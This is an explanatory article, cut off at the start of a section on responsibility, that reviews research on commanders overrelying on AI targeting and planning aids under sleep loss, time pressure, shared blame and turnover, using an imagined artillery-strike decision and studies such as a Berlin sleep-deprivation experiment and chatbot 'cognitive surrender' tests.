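# Human Overreliance on Machine Judgement in Military Command: Fatigue, Responsibility and Turnover

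## What overreliance is and how strain on a commander could cause it

Overreliance on automation means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Much of the early research was on pilots and their cockpit computers. The subject now extends to military command, because armed forces want software that ranks targets, drafts plans and forecasts how a battle will go, with a human officer approving or rejecting its output.

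Commanders make these decisions under strain. They go without sleep, and they answer for the lives of soldiers and civilians. Some are also new to the job because of turnover, the rate at which rotation, dismissal or loss replaces commanders and senior staff. Michael Hay, a research psychologist with the US Army, sets out a common worry in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that stress, fatigue and a flood of information already incline leaders to mental shortcuts, and that a quick, confident answer from a machine is an ideal one. He is less sure how large the effect is. He writes that a unit short of sleep "might" make many more errors by taking this shortcut than a rested one, and he wants the Army to find out in its training centres.

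### A recommended strike

An imaginary brigade commander is on duty at four in the morning, on the second night of an offensive. Her staff, the officers who gather information and prepare options for her, use a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information or recommends actions while a human formally decides. The software has used drone video and radio intercepts to classify a vehicle under some trees, beside a farm, as a rocket launcher. It has put the vehicle at the top of the target list and matched it with an artillery battery in range. A launcher could drive off within ten minutes. The commander can approve the strike, refuse it, or have her intelligence officer send a drone for a second look, which would take several of those minutes and leave another unit without its drone.

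The example is plausible. According to *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), officials and vendors propose using such software for tasks that include selecting artillery targets and pairing them with weapons, mapping enemy forces, generating courses of action and forecasting the outcome of combat. The paper distinguishes decision support from physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds, because it focuses on cases where a human uses the machine's output to make a decision.

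The vehicle is a launcher or it is not, and the commander follows the recommendation or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | The battery destroys a launcher | The battery destroys a farm lorry and whoever is near it |
| She rejects it | The launcher escapes and fires later | The lorry and the people near it survive |

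Acting on a machine's wrong recommendation is a commission error. Refusing a correct one is the opposite mistake. When the refusal comes from settled distrust, it is called algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. One lost launcher does not prove aversion, because the commander may have had a sound reason to doubt the classification that night.

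The table does not cover cases where the machine gives no alert. Suppose the software never marked the launcher, although a sentry had reported it by radio. A commander who fails to act because there was no alert makes an omission error. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, examined wrong advice and missing advice separately, each at the first failure after a run of correct performance. They connect wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. Automation bias here means using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Complacency means checking a machine less than its failure rate and the stakes call for. Researchers also use an older, broader term, "misuse", to cover all of these. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, equate misuse with overreliance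 and contrast it with "disuse", the neglect of automation that would have helped.

Ideally, a commander's reliance is calibrated, meaning that the commander follows a machine when it is likely to be right and overrides it when it is likely to be wrong. Being willing to override it is not enough. If a system is right in 95 cases out of 100, a commander who accepts every recommendation decides 95 cases correctly. One who rejects ten at random to show independence will reject, on average, 9.5 good recommendations and 0.5 bad ones, for an average of 86 correct decisions. Overriding helps only when something about the case, such as a second source or a known weakness of the software, helps the commander tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

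Commanders rarely know how accurate their system is where they are using it. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different, and operators cannot always tell that its performance has dropped. Apart from physics-based models, few models of combat at the tactical or operational level have ever been adequately validated. Accuracy of 95 per cent on a test range may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy in the field.

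Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, use the term automation bias only where the person had access to information that contradicted the machine, and they would exclude errors that an unreasonable workload forces on an operator. This restriction makes sense for philosophers asking what the operator did wrong, but it would remove much of the problem from the study of command. A commander who has twenty seconds per target and no second source may not be biased in their sense, but she can still refuse to fire. If she approves every strike, she relies on the machine more than its accuracy warrants. Overreliance, as defined above, includes her case even if someone else set the pace.

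### Accepting one recommendation and delegating many

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on a system or to over-delegate cognitive tasks to it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that users affected by it become less vigilant and give the system more responsibility than its designers intended. Both descriptions combine two acts that a commander would distinguish, relying too much on a system and delegating too much to it.

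When the commander approves the strike beside the farm, she accepts one recommendation. She has the details of the case, she could ask a question, and her approval covers only that vehicle. Delegation means explicitly giving a subordinate or a machine the authority to decide or act. She would be delegating if, at six the previous evening, she had ordered the battery to fire until dawn, without waking her, on any vehicle that the system classed as a launcher with high confidence and that stood well away from buildings. She would then be deciding a class of cases she had not seen. If the system identified forty such vehicles in a night and was wrong about one in twenty, she should expect two wrong strikes, and she would hear of them only afterwards, if at all.

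Delegation can still be the better choice. Kahn recounts that the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they do and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot watches and remains responsible. The Navy delegated this control in advance, in a flight manual, for one short manoeuvre that engineers understand thoroughly. An order about launchers and farm lorries is much harder to justify, though there is some case for it if the commander gives it while rested and uses the night to sleep.

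So a tired commander who delegates more is not necessarily overrelying. That depends on which class of cases she delegates and on who or what receives the authority. If she stays at her desk and approves forty recommendations unread, she is being complacent each time rather than delegating, because she has not explicitly granted any authority and formally made every decision herself. This may be more dangerous than the evening order, which at least contained a rule about buildings. Experiments that count how often people accept a machine's advice provide little evidence of how readily they would sign such an order.

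### Why people stop checking

The best-known explanation of overreliance is that people tend to make as little mental effort as they can. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors that follow when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. On this account, a pilot or commander relies on the machine because looking for evidence is work and the machine seems to have done it already, not because they think especially highly of computers.

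An early cockpit experiment by Mosier's group, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, shows how strongly automated advice can influence pilots. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. Hay notes that crews with automated cues in these flight-deck studies also talked less with one another before they decided. A commander relies on her staff to object, and they have less occasion to do so when a screen seems to have settled the matter.

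In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both the harm and the benefit of such shortcuts. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and reported their position at points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on another six occasions it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one of them obeyed none, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. Yet over the whole session the students with the aid performed better, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against about 84. Taking a machine away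 to prevent errors of overreliance can therefore bring back the errors it was preventing.

The students' beliefs about the aid make the result harder to attribute to blind faith. Skitka had told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate, and they remembered this. They even underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent when the true figure was 94. Yet they still followed its instructions when the gauges contradicted them. The students were undergraduates earning course credit, with nobody's life at risk, so their scores should not be used to estimate a commander's error rate.

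Jovchevski and colleagues describe a rival explanation, which they call the overtrust account. People credit the machine with more ability than it has, either because it has served them well so far or because of its reputation. In military affairs, a system's reputation can far exceed its performance. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement that AI completely eliminates uncertainty in the assessment of a situation, but no system can do that when assessing what an enemy will choose next.

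The accounts differ over what happens to contrary evidence. Someone saving effort never looks at it, while someone who overtrusts the machine may look, see the discrepancy and conclude that the other source must be wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias, which they regard as something close to negligence, and the second strong automation bias, which they regard as deference. Skitka made much the same distinction and tested it in studies that showed people the automated and ordinary information with equal prominence, so that failing to look could no longer explain a commission error. How hard the evidence is to reach seems to matter. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and her co-workers found in one study that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted obedience when all the data were in easy reach, but that vigilance and effort mattered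 more than belief when information was harder to get. The commander's evidence is hard to get, since she must borrow a drone and lose minutes to take a second look, so strain would probably affect her mainly by reducing the effort she makes.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, used attention to connect the research on complacency with the research on automation bias. In the experiments they reviewed, complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. An operator who must steer, talk and watch a reliable machine will take attention from the machine. Commission errors can happen in the same way, when the operator doesn't attend to evidence that would have shown the advice was wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey also trace both complacency and bias to overtrust in the proper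 working of the system, and they count time pressure, workload and the way accountability is shared among the conditions that alter the result. In their review, bias also tends to be greater when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis. Jovchevski and colleagues, however, cite a later review that found automation bias in single tasks as well, such as reading electrocardiograms or looking for cancer in scans. A commander with one target and no distractions is therefore perhaps at less risk, but could still rely too much on the machine.

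None of these accounts was developed for exhausted people, for whom the usual starting point is psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control model. According to this model, people who are under stress or short of sleep work harder to protect their performance on the main task. As a result, they become more selective about what they attend to and do worse on lesser tasks. *Effects of Sleep-Deprivation and User-Interface on Complex Performance* (Hockey and colleagues, 1998) tested the model on sleep-deprived people running a simulated life-support system.

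Applied to the strike, Hockey's theory does not settle whether checking the machine is part of the commander's main task or a lesser one. If she sees her task as getting fire on launchers before they move, she will treat checking as an extra and drop it when she is tired. If she sees her task as deciding correctly whether to fire, she will keep checking and let her reports go unwritten and her radio calls unanswered.

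But effort does not protect every kind of decision. Harrison and Horne (2000), reviewing research on sleep loss and decisions, report that people still do well after short-term sleep loss on complex tasks that follow rules and logic, apparently because they find these tasks interesting and try harder. Despite the effort, they do worse on decisions that involve unexpected events, revising a plan, competing distractions or effective communication. Spotting a machine's mistake is largely work of this second kind. A tired commander may complete every step of the verification drill and still fail to see that the shape under the trees is wrong for a launcher, or fail to understand what the intelligence officer is trying to tell her.

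### When checking pays

A small calculation with invented numbers brings these ideas together and illustrates when a check is worth the effort to the person deciding. It does not describe how she actually thinks.

Let p be her estimate of the chance that the machine is wrong, and d the chance that a check reveals the error. L is the loss she would bear from acting on wrong advice, and c is the burden of checking, in the same units. Assume that a check never spoils a right answer. If she acts without checking, her expected loss is p × L. If she checks, she bears c and still misses a share of the errors, so her expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking therefore lowers her expected loss by p × d × L − c, so she does better to check if p × d × L exceeds c.

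| Commander | p | d | L | c | p × d × L | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, experienced, alone to blame | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Tired | 0.05 | 0.5 | 100 | 3 | 2.5 | No |
| Shares the blame | 0.05 | 0.8 | 40 | 2 | 1.6 | No |
| New and too trusting | 0.02 | 0.8 | 100 | 2 | 1.6 | No |

A tired commander is less likely to notice an error when she checks the machine's recommendation, as one would expect from Harrison and Horne's review, and checking takes her more effort. The rested commander in the top row should check whenever she thinks the machine has more than a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, but for the tired commander the threshold is 6 per cent. If the tired commander puts the chance between those figures, by this arithmetic she is not being careless when she accepts the recommendation unchecked, because the check is not worth the effort for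 her, though it would be for a rested deputy.

Blame works differently because only the commander's own share of the consequences shrinks, while the farm and the people in it are worth as much as before. Hay explains how this could happen. An officer who trusts her own judgement and gets it wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the system can say that she used the most advanced tool available. If the harm from a wrong strike is 100 and she expects to bear only 40 of it, she will skip checks that everyone else would want her to make. This meets the full definition of complacency, since the stakes called for those checks.

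Whether a machine shields anyone from responsibility depends on the institution. Kahn expects armed forces to write rules that hold commanders and operators responsible for accidents with autonomous systems, as they already do when a ship runs aground. Under such rules L stays at 100, and it could go higher if a board of inquiry treats failing to check a recommendation as negligence in itself. Responsibility for lives is by itself a reason to check more. The argument that it leads to overreliance works only if the recommendation takes some of that responsibility away, or the commander believes it does.

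The newcomer misjudges p, the chance that the machine is wrong. She thinks it is wrong one time in fifty when it is wrong one time in twenty, so she wrongly concludes that checking is not worth the effort. She may have come from a post with better software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system trusted other, possibly weaker systems just as much. They also cite research in which slight familiarity with a technology made people overconfident about it. But according to the same passage, complete ignorance leads to fear and rejection, which would make the newest commanders the most sceptical.

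Experience does not correct p reliably either. People who have seen an algorithm err often avoid it afterwards even when it outperforms them, so an experienced commander may go from trusting a system to avoiding it. If the system has not yet failed, its users have only seen it work. Jovchevski and colleagues gather mixed evidence on experience. Less experienced radiologists reading mammograms were more likely to follow wrong advice from an AI system, while in a study of pilots the experienced ones were more prone to omission errors. A year in post probably helps a commander most if someone has noticed the machine fail during that year.

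The strains add up. For a tired newcomer who expects to share the blame, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 40, or 0.4, while c is 3, so a modest improvement in any one of these numbers would not change her decision. Strains can also offset each other, and in theory exhaustion could make a commander more likely to check, because knowing that she is exhausted may make her afraid of a mistake. Suppose that d stays at 0.5 and c at 3, as in the table, but L, the weight she gives to a wrong strike, rises from 100 to 150. The check is then worth 3.75 to her and she makes it, as she would with any L above 120. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita make the general point that stress, workload and time pressure can make automation bias worse or reduce it. Reasoning alone cannot show which way a real commander would go, because nobody has measured her d, c or L.

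Assuming that a check never spoils a right answer also makes checking look better than it is. Suppose that checking makes the rested commander reject one in twenty right recommendations, and that each launcher she lets go counts as a loss of 40. This adds 0.95 × 0.05 × 40, or 1.9, to the expected loss from checking and brings it to 3.9, against a benefit of 4, so checking is barely worthwhile. Somebody who is both tired and frightened might check every recommendation, reject many sound ones and do worse than if she had accepted them all. To tell whether strain has harmed a commander's decisions, one therefore has to know how many right and how many wrong recommendations she accepted, as well as how many she checked.

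### Three predictions

If fatigue makes people rely too much on machines, as is commonly feared, people short of sleep will probably look at less of the available evidence before accepting a machine's advice, and follow wrong advice more often than rested people using the same machine. If tired people instead fear error and treat checking as part of the main task, they will probably look at more evidence, take longer and neglect other duties.

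Commanders who answer for lives can be expected to accept more recommendations unchecked, and to delegate more, only if part of the blame for a bad result would fall on the machine or its makers. Those who expect to bear all the blame can be expected to check more and keep more decisions for themselves.

If turnover contributes to overreliance, commanders and staff officers who are new to a system should follow its wrong recommendations more often than those who have served with it long enough to see it fail, and errors of overreliance should rise after a change of command. This prediction would fail if newcomers were wary, or if their predecessors had become just as complacent after long success with the system.

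## Experiments on sleep loss, stress and time pressure

### One night without sleep

In 2011, psychologists in Berlin came close to testing the fatigue prediction directly. They had 32 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Each student did this once in the daytime and once before dawn, after more than 20 hours awake. The students checked the aid more thoroughly when they were tired. When it finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 7 of the 16 students who saw the error in the daytime session followed it, compared with 1 of the 16 who saw it in the night session.

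In the simulation, automatic systems regulate oxygen, pressure and the other conditions in the capsule until something breaks, such as a valve that starts to leak. An alarm comes on and a clock starts. The student must work out the cause and pick the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes a minute, during which the student controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the choice is wrong, the alarm stays on and the manual work continues. The student also has two side tasks: entering the carbon dioxide level every minute, and clicking an icon about twice a minute, as fast as possible, to confirm the link with the cabin.

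Half the students had an aid that only named the fault. The other half had one that also carried out every step of the response once the student confirmed. Both groups could check the diagnosis by clicking on readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used the same simulation and reported that most diagnoses took two to four readings to verify, so a few clicks were usually enough to tell whether the aid was right.

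The students practised for four hours, passed a test, and were explicitly warned that the aid was very reliable but not perfect and that they should check it. They then worked two sessions a week apart, one starting at ten in the morning and the other at four in the morning, and half of them did the day session first. The aid was switched on for the middle two hours of each session and diagnosed 18 faults correctly each time. The students did not know that it would then get one wrong at the end of those two hours in the second session, after 36 correct diagnoses.

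| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Average time from alarm to first repair order, with the aid | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the necessary readings opened first | 92% | 97% |
| Average sleepiness, self-rated from 1 to 7 | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Average reaction time in a separate test | 293 ms | 309 ms |

Sleepy people do most things more slowly, so the extra three seconds prove little by themselves. The larger share of readings opened at night is better evidence of careful checking, because slowness would not cause it. The daytime errors support the same conclusion. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had opened about 76 per cent of the necessary readings over the session, and had checked less as the aid kept being right. For the faulty diagnosis itself they opened 62 per cent, while the nine who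 caught the error opened all of them. At night, students kept checking at a high rate throughout the session.

This is the opposite of what Hay and others fear. The students treated checking as part of the main task and saved effort elsewhere. At night they took longer to click the link icon, and their responses slowed further as the session went on, but they entered the carbon dioxide level about as reliably as by day. They also reported working harder. Hockey's theory allows for either response, but the Berlin psychologists had thought tired people might check less to save effort, because Hockey's group had seen sleep-deprived operators of a similar system gather less information.

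Sleepy students with the more automated aid repaired faults as quickly as they did by day, whereas those whose aid only named the fault were slower at first. But when the psychologists switched the aids off for the last 40 minutes, students who had been using the more automated one had much more trouble at night than by day. A headquarters that relies on planning software through the night could have similar trouble if it loses the software to jamming or a power cut at five in the morning.

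With only 32 students, the difference could be due to chance. If sleep had no effect, a gap at least as wide as 7 against 1 would occur about one time in 27, by an exact test on the two counts. If one more sleepy student had followed the wrong diagnosis, the chance would have been about one in nine. The daytime result, 7 of 16 or 44 per cent, looks typical. Manzey and his co-workers report that between 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in two earlier studies with this kind of task. The night-time figure of 6 per cent is well below that range.

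The conditions also favoured careful checking. The students had been warned before their first session that the aid could err, the evidence was a few clicks away, and they had little else to do. The psychologists suggest that some of the extra checking may have been a way of staying awake, in which case it could disappear under a heavier workload. They tested one night without sleep, no lives were at stake, and each student encountered only one error. In the earlier calculation's terms, d, the chance that a check reveals the error, was close to 1, and c, the burden of checking, was small. The commander with a vehicle under some trees has neither advantage. Applying the result to her requires knowing how sleep loss affects the judgement she would use when she looks.

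### Sleep loss and decisions without a machine

People short of sleep can usually still do rule-based tasks, such as comparing a few readings with a known fault pattern. Harrison and Horne's review describes an old experiment in which naval personnel played two simulated battle games. In one game, they tracked and intercepted targets as well after sleep loss as before. In the other, they had to plan ahead and weigh the costs and benefits of each move, and they did much worse after 30 hours awake. The experimenter blamed boredom, but Harrison and Horne think sleep loss directly impairs the planning and mental imagery that the second game required.

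A field exercise in the same review shows how this can happen in a military team. Soldiers took part in a simulated operation planned to last up to 80 hours without a break. At around 36 hours they began to lose track of critical tasks, stopped adding incoming information to their maps, and put off jobs they had earlier done promptly. An officer can check a machine's recommendation against the map only if the map is current. After a day and a half, her staff may have stopped updating it, so she could miss an error in the recommendation even if she checks.

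Harrison and Horne also ran a business game in which players had to promote a product in an increasingly crowded market. After 36 hours without sleep, the players went bankrupt or nearly so. They kept repeating decisions that had worked earlier and put effort into things that made no difference. Yet on a separate test they could still absorb and reason about long, complicated texts. A tired commander might understand an intelligence report and still fail to change her plan in response.

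Ferguson's article for Washington State University, *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, describes an experiment there by Paul Whitney and his colleagues that isolated the effect of sleep loss on the use of feedback. Twenty-six healthy adults lived in a laboratory for six days, and half of them, chosen at random, went 62 hours without sleep. Participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each. Responding to some numbers earned pretend money and responding to others lost it, so participants had to learn from the results which was which. After both groups had begun to learn, the researchers reversed the values. Rested participants adjusted within 8 to 16 numbers, while the sleep-deprived had almost no success even after 40.

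This matters when a machine that has been right starts to be wrong. Suppose targeting software works well until midnight, when the enemy begins parking farm lorries under the same netting as its launchers. The Berlin students could catch an error because the contradicting evidence was on the screen. A commander who had to infer the change from reports of what her shells had hit would have to relearn a rule, and after two nights awake she might keep trusting the software long after a rested officer had stopped. But this is an inference from two very different experiments. Whitney's participants had been awake for 62 hours, about three times as long as the Berlin students, and had no machine to rely on.

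The Berlin psychologists suggested that their tired students checked more because sleep loss makes people less willing to take risks, and they cited two earlier studies to that effect. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*. They kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours and had them gamble on dice, and the students shifted towards riskier bets. The students still made good use of feedback after a win, but poorer use of it after a loss. Changes often appeared after 15 or 20 hours, about as long as the Berlin students had been awake. In a card game that Harrison and Horne describe, sleepless players also kept choosing packs that lost them money.

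If the students did not check more out of greater caution, they may have been compensating for an impairment they knew about. A commander would do the same only if she noticed that she was impaired. Harrison and Horne include insight into one's own performance among the skills that real-life decisions require and that even one night without sleep can damage. The Berlin students needed less of this insight because they knew they were in a study with a night session.

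There is also evidence that sleepy people are easier to sway. Harrison and Horne cite studies in which people short of sleep were less confident, less discriminating with ambiguous material, more open to leading remarks and readier to change their account of an event they had seen, particularly after someone criticised their first version. None of these studies involved advice from a machine, but a label reading "rocket launcher, 94 per cent" over a blurred image could well work as a leading remark. This suggestibility is perhaps the best reason not to apply the Berlin result to target identification, where a second look often yields another ambiguous picture.

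Identifying a target also depends on quick judgements that people cannot easily put into rules. UT News' *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows* reports a 2009 experiment by Todd Maddox and David Schnyer of the University of Texas, in which 49 West Point cadets sorted items into categories twice, a day apart. Gut feeling works better than explicit rules in this task. The 28 cadets who slept between sessions improved from 74 to 78.3 per cent correct, while the 21 who stayed awake fell from 73.1 to 70.7. The drop was much larger among the sleepless cadets who switched from gut feeling to rules.

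The two groups' changes differed by less than seven points, which is modest, and the cadets varied a good deal. Still, the difference suggests that a tired officer who responds to fatigue by working through a checklist, as the Berlin students in effect did, may do well when the checklist contains the answer and worse when the answer depends on overall appearance.

Commanders on campaign more often sleep too little for weeks than miss one whole night. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* examines this chronic sleep loss and offers the tentative interpretation that people who are short of sleep may put less effort into combining feedback over time while remaining responsive to rewards. They would then notice each success without adding up the failures. This habit would be especially unhelpful for someone supervising a machine that is usually right, but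 the experiment was about people's own choices and did not test whether they would follow a machine.

### Time pressure

Experiments on time pressure have produced conflicting results. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* describes an experiment in which people searched for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

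Time pressure can make people rely too much on an aid, but it can also stop them from ignoring good advice. In related experiments, operators with a highly reliable aid and plenty of time tended to ignore its advice, and they did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure they followed the advice and did as well as the aid or better. Later work suggested that time pressure helped in this way only when the target was hard to find. A commander in a hurry also has less opportunity to find out how reliable her aid is.

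Researchers who had people screen X-rays of luggage found no such benefit. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds per bag, and worked alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid gave its advice before people had looked at the bag, time pressure reduced performance both with and without the aid. When the advice came after they had inspected the bag, time pressure reduced performance only among those working without an aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either arrangement, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The order could matter in a command post too, since most software shows its recommendation before the officer has formed a view.

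Of these tasks, missile-strike planning is the closest to a commander's work. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System for Strike Planning* describes an experiment in which planners matched missiles to missions, with requirements that changed towards the end. Planners used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but their approach to solving the problem did not change significantly. The increased use is not by itself a sign of overreliance, because a planner may use the tool to compare options she then rejects.

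Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reviewed this mixed record and then asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images with estimates from a working AI system, which was accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest. Half the images in each round had a time limit. In about 7 per cent of the assisted judgements, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong estimate. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the errors were larger.

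Both can be true because the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. They modelled the expert's final answer as a weighted average, (1 − w) × I + w × A, where I is her first estimate, A is the machine's estimate and w is the weight she gives the machine's. Suppose the truth is 20 per cent, she first says 20, and the machine says 40. With a weight of 0.4 she ends at 28, and with a weight of 0.6 she ends at 32. Both answers are on the wrong side of the threshold, so each counts as one error, but the second is further from the truth.

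In the experiment, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. Under time pressure they gave it more weight, but still slightly less than their own. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more.

The 7 per cent amounts to about 40 cases if every expert judged every image, which is too few to detect a moderate difference in frequency between timed and untimed images. The experts also always worked alone first and with the AI second. Tumour-cell estimates vary a lot even between specialists, so some experts might have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without the AI's advice.

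The distinction between frequency and severity matters to a commander because she usually has to choose between firing and not firing. A decision to shell a farm can't be slightly wrong in the way a percentage estimate can. Giving the machine's assessment a little more weight makes no difference to most such decisions, but when her own judgement and the machine's assessment support opposite choices, whether she fires depends on that extra weight.

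### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran a larger test of time pressure at the University of Pennsylvania, using a chatbot instead of a specialised aid. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny and letting it replace one's own reasoning. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought, and could consult the chatbot on each. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

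In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71 per cent right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. These two figures include the many puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it four times out of five. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

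The second experiment gave 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 people as long as they liked.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved a puzzle for which they had no chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

People in a hurry followed right advice somewhat less often and wrong advice no more often, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically reliable. Haste hurt them mainly by making them worse at the puzzles. Shaw and Nave also counted running out of time as a wrong answer.

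A more alarming figure from the same paper has spread further. Gupta (2026) applied the experiments to war in a Stanford Daily opinion piece, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, and wrote that people's odds of following a wrong AI answer instead of overruling it were about three times as high when they had only 30 seconds to respond. The figure is real, but it comes from an analysis of all three experiments together and compares following the wrong answer with rejecting it and then solving the puzzle correctly. It leaves out people who rejected the chatbot's answer and gave a different wrong one.

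Time pressure moved many people into that omitted group. With a time limit, people successfully overrode a wrong answer in only 6.2 per cent of cases, about 12 percentage points fewer than without a limit. About 8 of those points came from people who rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong, and the other 4 or so came from more people following it. The odds tripled largely because hurried people who rejected the chatbot's answer could not find the right one themselves. The estimated increase in the odds is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true effect could be close to zero.

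The remedy depends on how haste causes errors. A reminder to be sceptical might help if haste makes people believe the machine, but if it leaves them unable to work out a better answer, scepticism alone will produce a different mistake. A commander with half a minute may sense that the classification is wrong and still not know whether to fire. Unlike a puzzle, though, a strike often has a safe default, and she can refuse it without identifying the vehicle.

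In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to reduce surrender. They paid some people 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery for 20 dollars, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people who received neither payment nor feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at judging when to rely on it. Since everyone who got the money also got the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

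If feedback accounted for much of the improvement, sleep loss may make the remedy less effective. Whitney's sleep-deprived volunteers could hardly use feedback once the rule had changed, and those whom Xu and colleagues tested made poorer use of bad news. Telling staff each morning which of the software's classifications had proved wrong might improve their reliance on it a good deal if they were rested, but much less if they were exhausted.

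Other differences between the chatbot experiments and the Berlin one would make surrender more common in Pennsylvania whatever the strain. The Berlin students had trained on the system for hours, knew which readings to open and had been warned to check. The puzzle-solvers were laypeople who could check the chatbot only against their own reasoning, and its wrong answer was the one most people find tempting. They also chose when to consult it, presumably often when they were stuck. A trained intelligence officer with a second sensor is more like the Berlin students. A staff officer who asks a chatbot to summarise an unfamiliar sector, and has nothing to compare the summary with, is closer to the puzzle-solvers.

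### Strains in combination

Of the strains tested in these experiments, only time pressure made people rely more on a machine, and only in some tasks. Drone operators depended more on their aid and pathologists gave the AI's figure more weight, but people solving puzzles followed wrong advice about as often with a countdown as without. One night without sleep reduced overreliance in the only experiment that combined it with a decision aid. That result is enough to reject the claim that tiredness in general makes people defer to machines, but not enough to conclude that a tired commander is safe.

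The tired students stayed accurate by taking longer. They took 22.7 seconds on average from the alarm to the first repair order, about 16 per cent longer than by day, and had no deadline. A 20-second limit would have left just enough time for the average daytime response, but not for the average night-time one. A commander who is both exhausted and rushed may therefore make errors that these students avoided by taking longer. None of these researchers tested sleep-deprived people with both a decision aid and a deadline, although exhaustion and haste often coincide in war because AI-assisted targeting can shorten the time available for each decision.

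The experiments also did not frighten participants. A countdown on a puzzle makes people hurry but does not make them fear for their lives, so the time-pressure results are weak evidence about acute stress. If Hockey's model also applies to fear, a commander under shellfire may concentrate on firing back quickly, and checking may be the first task they drop.

Weeks of broken sleep are another gap in the research. The most useful next experiment would be fairly simple. It would limit trained staff officers to five hours' sleep a night for two weeks, give them a targeting aid that becomes less accurate halfway through, set deadlines for some of their decisions, and count how many right and wrong recommendations they accept.

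## Experiments on responsibility, blame and delegation

The volunteers in the sleep and time-pressure experiments bore little responsibility, because their mistakes harmed nobody outside the laboratory. A commander is responsible for the people she shells and the soldiers she fails to protect. The worry is that this burden will lead her to hand decisions to a machine.

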